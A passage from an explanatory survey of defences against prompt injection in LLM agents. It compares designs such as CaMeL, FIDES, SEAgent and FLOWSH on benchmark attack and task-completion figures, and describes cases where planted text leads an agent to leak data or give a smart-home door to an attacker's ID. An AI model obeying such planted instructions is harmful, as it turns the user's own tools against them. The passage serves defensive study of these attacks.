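The subagent would also inherit only the parts of its parent's memory that suit its role. A shared log would let the parent withdraw an instruction it later finds to be malicious, even from subagents that already have it.

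Cai and colleagues argue that these measures would have stopped their attacks but report no tests of a working version. The measures should work well for the joke-teller, which needs almost no rights. They would have helped less in He and colleagues' experiments, where the subagent had to install and start an application, so its role would have included running commands.

### The Rule of Two

A developer who can't rebuild an agent around labels can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of them in any session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

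The agent in the notes example has all three. The developer could run it in a container without private files, let it read only pages from trusted authors, or require approval for what it writes. Meta also allows an agent to change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could do its research online, then lose all outside communication before it opens internal systems.

Another option is to start a new session with an empty context, but this only helps if the untrusted text doesn't carry over. The page's author may have shaped any summary that the first session passes to the second. Meta also acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

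### Safety and lost usefulness

Most of the safety results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, some of which include planted instructions. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on API-Bank, which tests whether an agent makes the right tool calls. Kim and colleagues wrote their own office tasks and attacks and used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each pair of figures compares an unprotected agent with a protected one.

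| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | AgentDojo: 152 → 0 attacks | AgentDojo: 84% → 50% of tasks |
| IsolateGPT, tested by Ji and colleagues | AgentDojo: 39.1% → 0.8% | API-Bank: 70% → 54% with one tool, 79% → 37% with two, 63% → 37% with more |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo: 39.1% → 0% | API-Bank: 70% → 75% with one tool, 79% → 71% with two, 63% → 68% with more |
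| FLOWSH without approvals, with GPT-6.2 Sol | Own attacks: 100% → 0% | Own tasks: 94% → 59%; Terminal-Bench: 78% → 62% |

The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. Cai and colleagues cite provable security on 67% of AgentDojo tasks for CaMeL, while *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Unprotected agents also fail some tasks, so the loss due to CaMeL is less than a third of tasks.

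FLOWSH faced the most demanding safety test. Kim and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output as soon as the model reads the planted text. Under that assumption, all 51 attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded, and none of the 40 attacks on FLOWSH did. This result does not depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists prompt injection, so it should hold for other models too.

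FIDES stopped every attack, but so did a simple agent with the same policies and no hidden variables. The simple agent completed only 42% of tasks, so the variables made the agent more useful but no safer. FIDES's lead in task completion grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger model. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks to these defenses.

SEAgent seems to interfere very little with tasks in API-Bank, but that benchmark has no attacks and few tasks in which outside text leads to a sensitive action. Ji and colleagues do not report how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completes, although that benchmark would test its rules harder. They switched the rules off in their multi-agent tests, so the success rates and overhead from those tests do not show how much the rules would interfere with tasks. In another version of API-Bank, SEAgent's memory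 component lowered the score on two-tool tasks from 74% to 50%.

Wu and colleagues found no loss of functionality in IsolateGPT on a different benchmark, and a delay of under 30% for about three-quarters of requests. Ji and colleagues found large losses of functionality and more than double the running time. Ji and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but they also used a larger and more realistic set of tasks.

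### Who writes the labels and policies

In all these systems, someone has to decide which sources to trust. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's main limitations, because users have to write policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, finds such policies hard to think through and is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users.

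The tests mostly avoid this difficulty. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of AgentDojo's attacks uses. Developers have no such list for real attacks. SEAgent's rule against emailing personal data names one email tool, and the data-theft attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, all send the data by email. SEAgent's perfect score on InjecAgent shows that its rules work when they match the attack.

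Some of the labels are also doubtful. SEAgent blocked two legitimate API-Bank tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted in real use, although anyone can edit it. Kim and colleagues treated package repositories as trusted, but the attackers in the Cline and Nx cases distributed their software through npm. An agent that installed a tampered package in an otherwise trusted session would still count as trusted.

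### Correct plans with wrong data

Ji and colleagues also attacked CaMeL. In a simulated smart home, the owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps in the right order, but an attacker had added text to the message, and the quarantined model returned the attacker's ID.

The attack shows that a fixed plan is not enough, but it is a weaker argument against CaMeL as a whole. The interpreter had a record that the ID came from an untrusted message, and a policy could have made it ask the owner before granting access. Ji and colleagues don't mention such a policy in their test. SEAgent's rule would probably have blocked the attacker, but also the owner's legitimate request, because both use an ID from the same message.

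Labels record only where data came from, so a false statement from a permitted source passes every check. In the notes example, none of the designs stops the page from adding an error to the summary. Such an error is much less harmful than losing a private document, as long as the user remembers that the notes contain a stranger's claims.

### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

The designs are least useful when the agent must read something before it knows what to do. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES deliberately blocks most of them. Fixing a bug from a public report is a similar task. According to a paper quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, general-purpose agents are unlikely to give meaningful guarantees while they and their defences rely on current language models.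 The paper recommends building agents for narrower purposes.

Without approvals, FLOWSH completed all 24 runs of office tasks that involved only trusted data or only public data, but just 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted and confidential data. This combination is common in the work people give to local agents.

Approvals recover most of the loss. With a perfect approver, who rejects every action an attacker has influenced and accepts all others, FLOWSH completed 21 of those 27 runs. Across all the office tasks, FLOWSH needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an agent that must ask about every action it can't prove safe. The figures were 0.4 and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first request the approver saw was for the attack itself.

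Real users do not review every permission prompt carefully. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users accept about 93% of Claude Code's prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Showing fewer prompts, and naming the affected files and servers in each one, should help, but the researchers have not yet tested whether this improves people's decisions.
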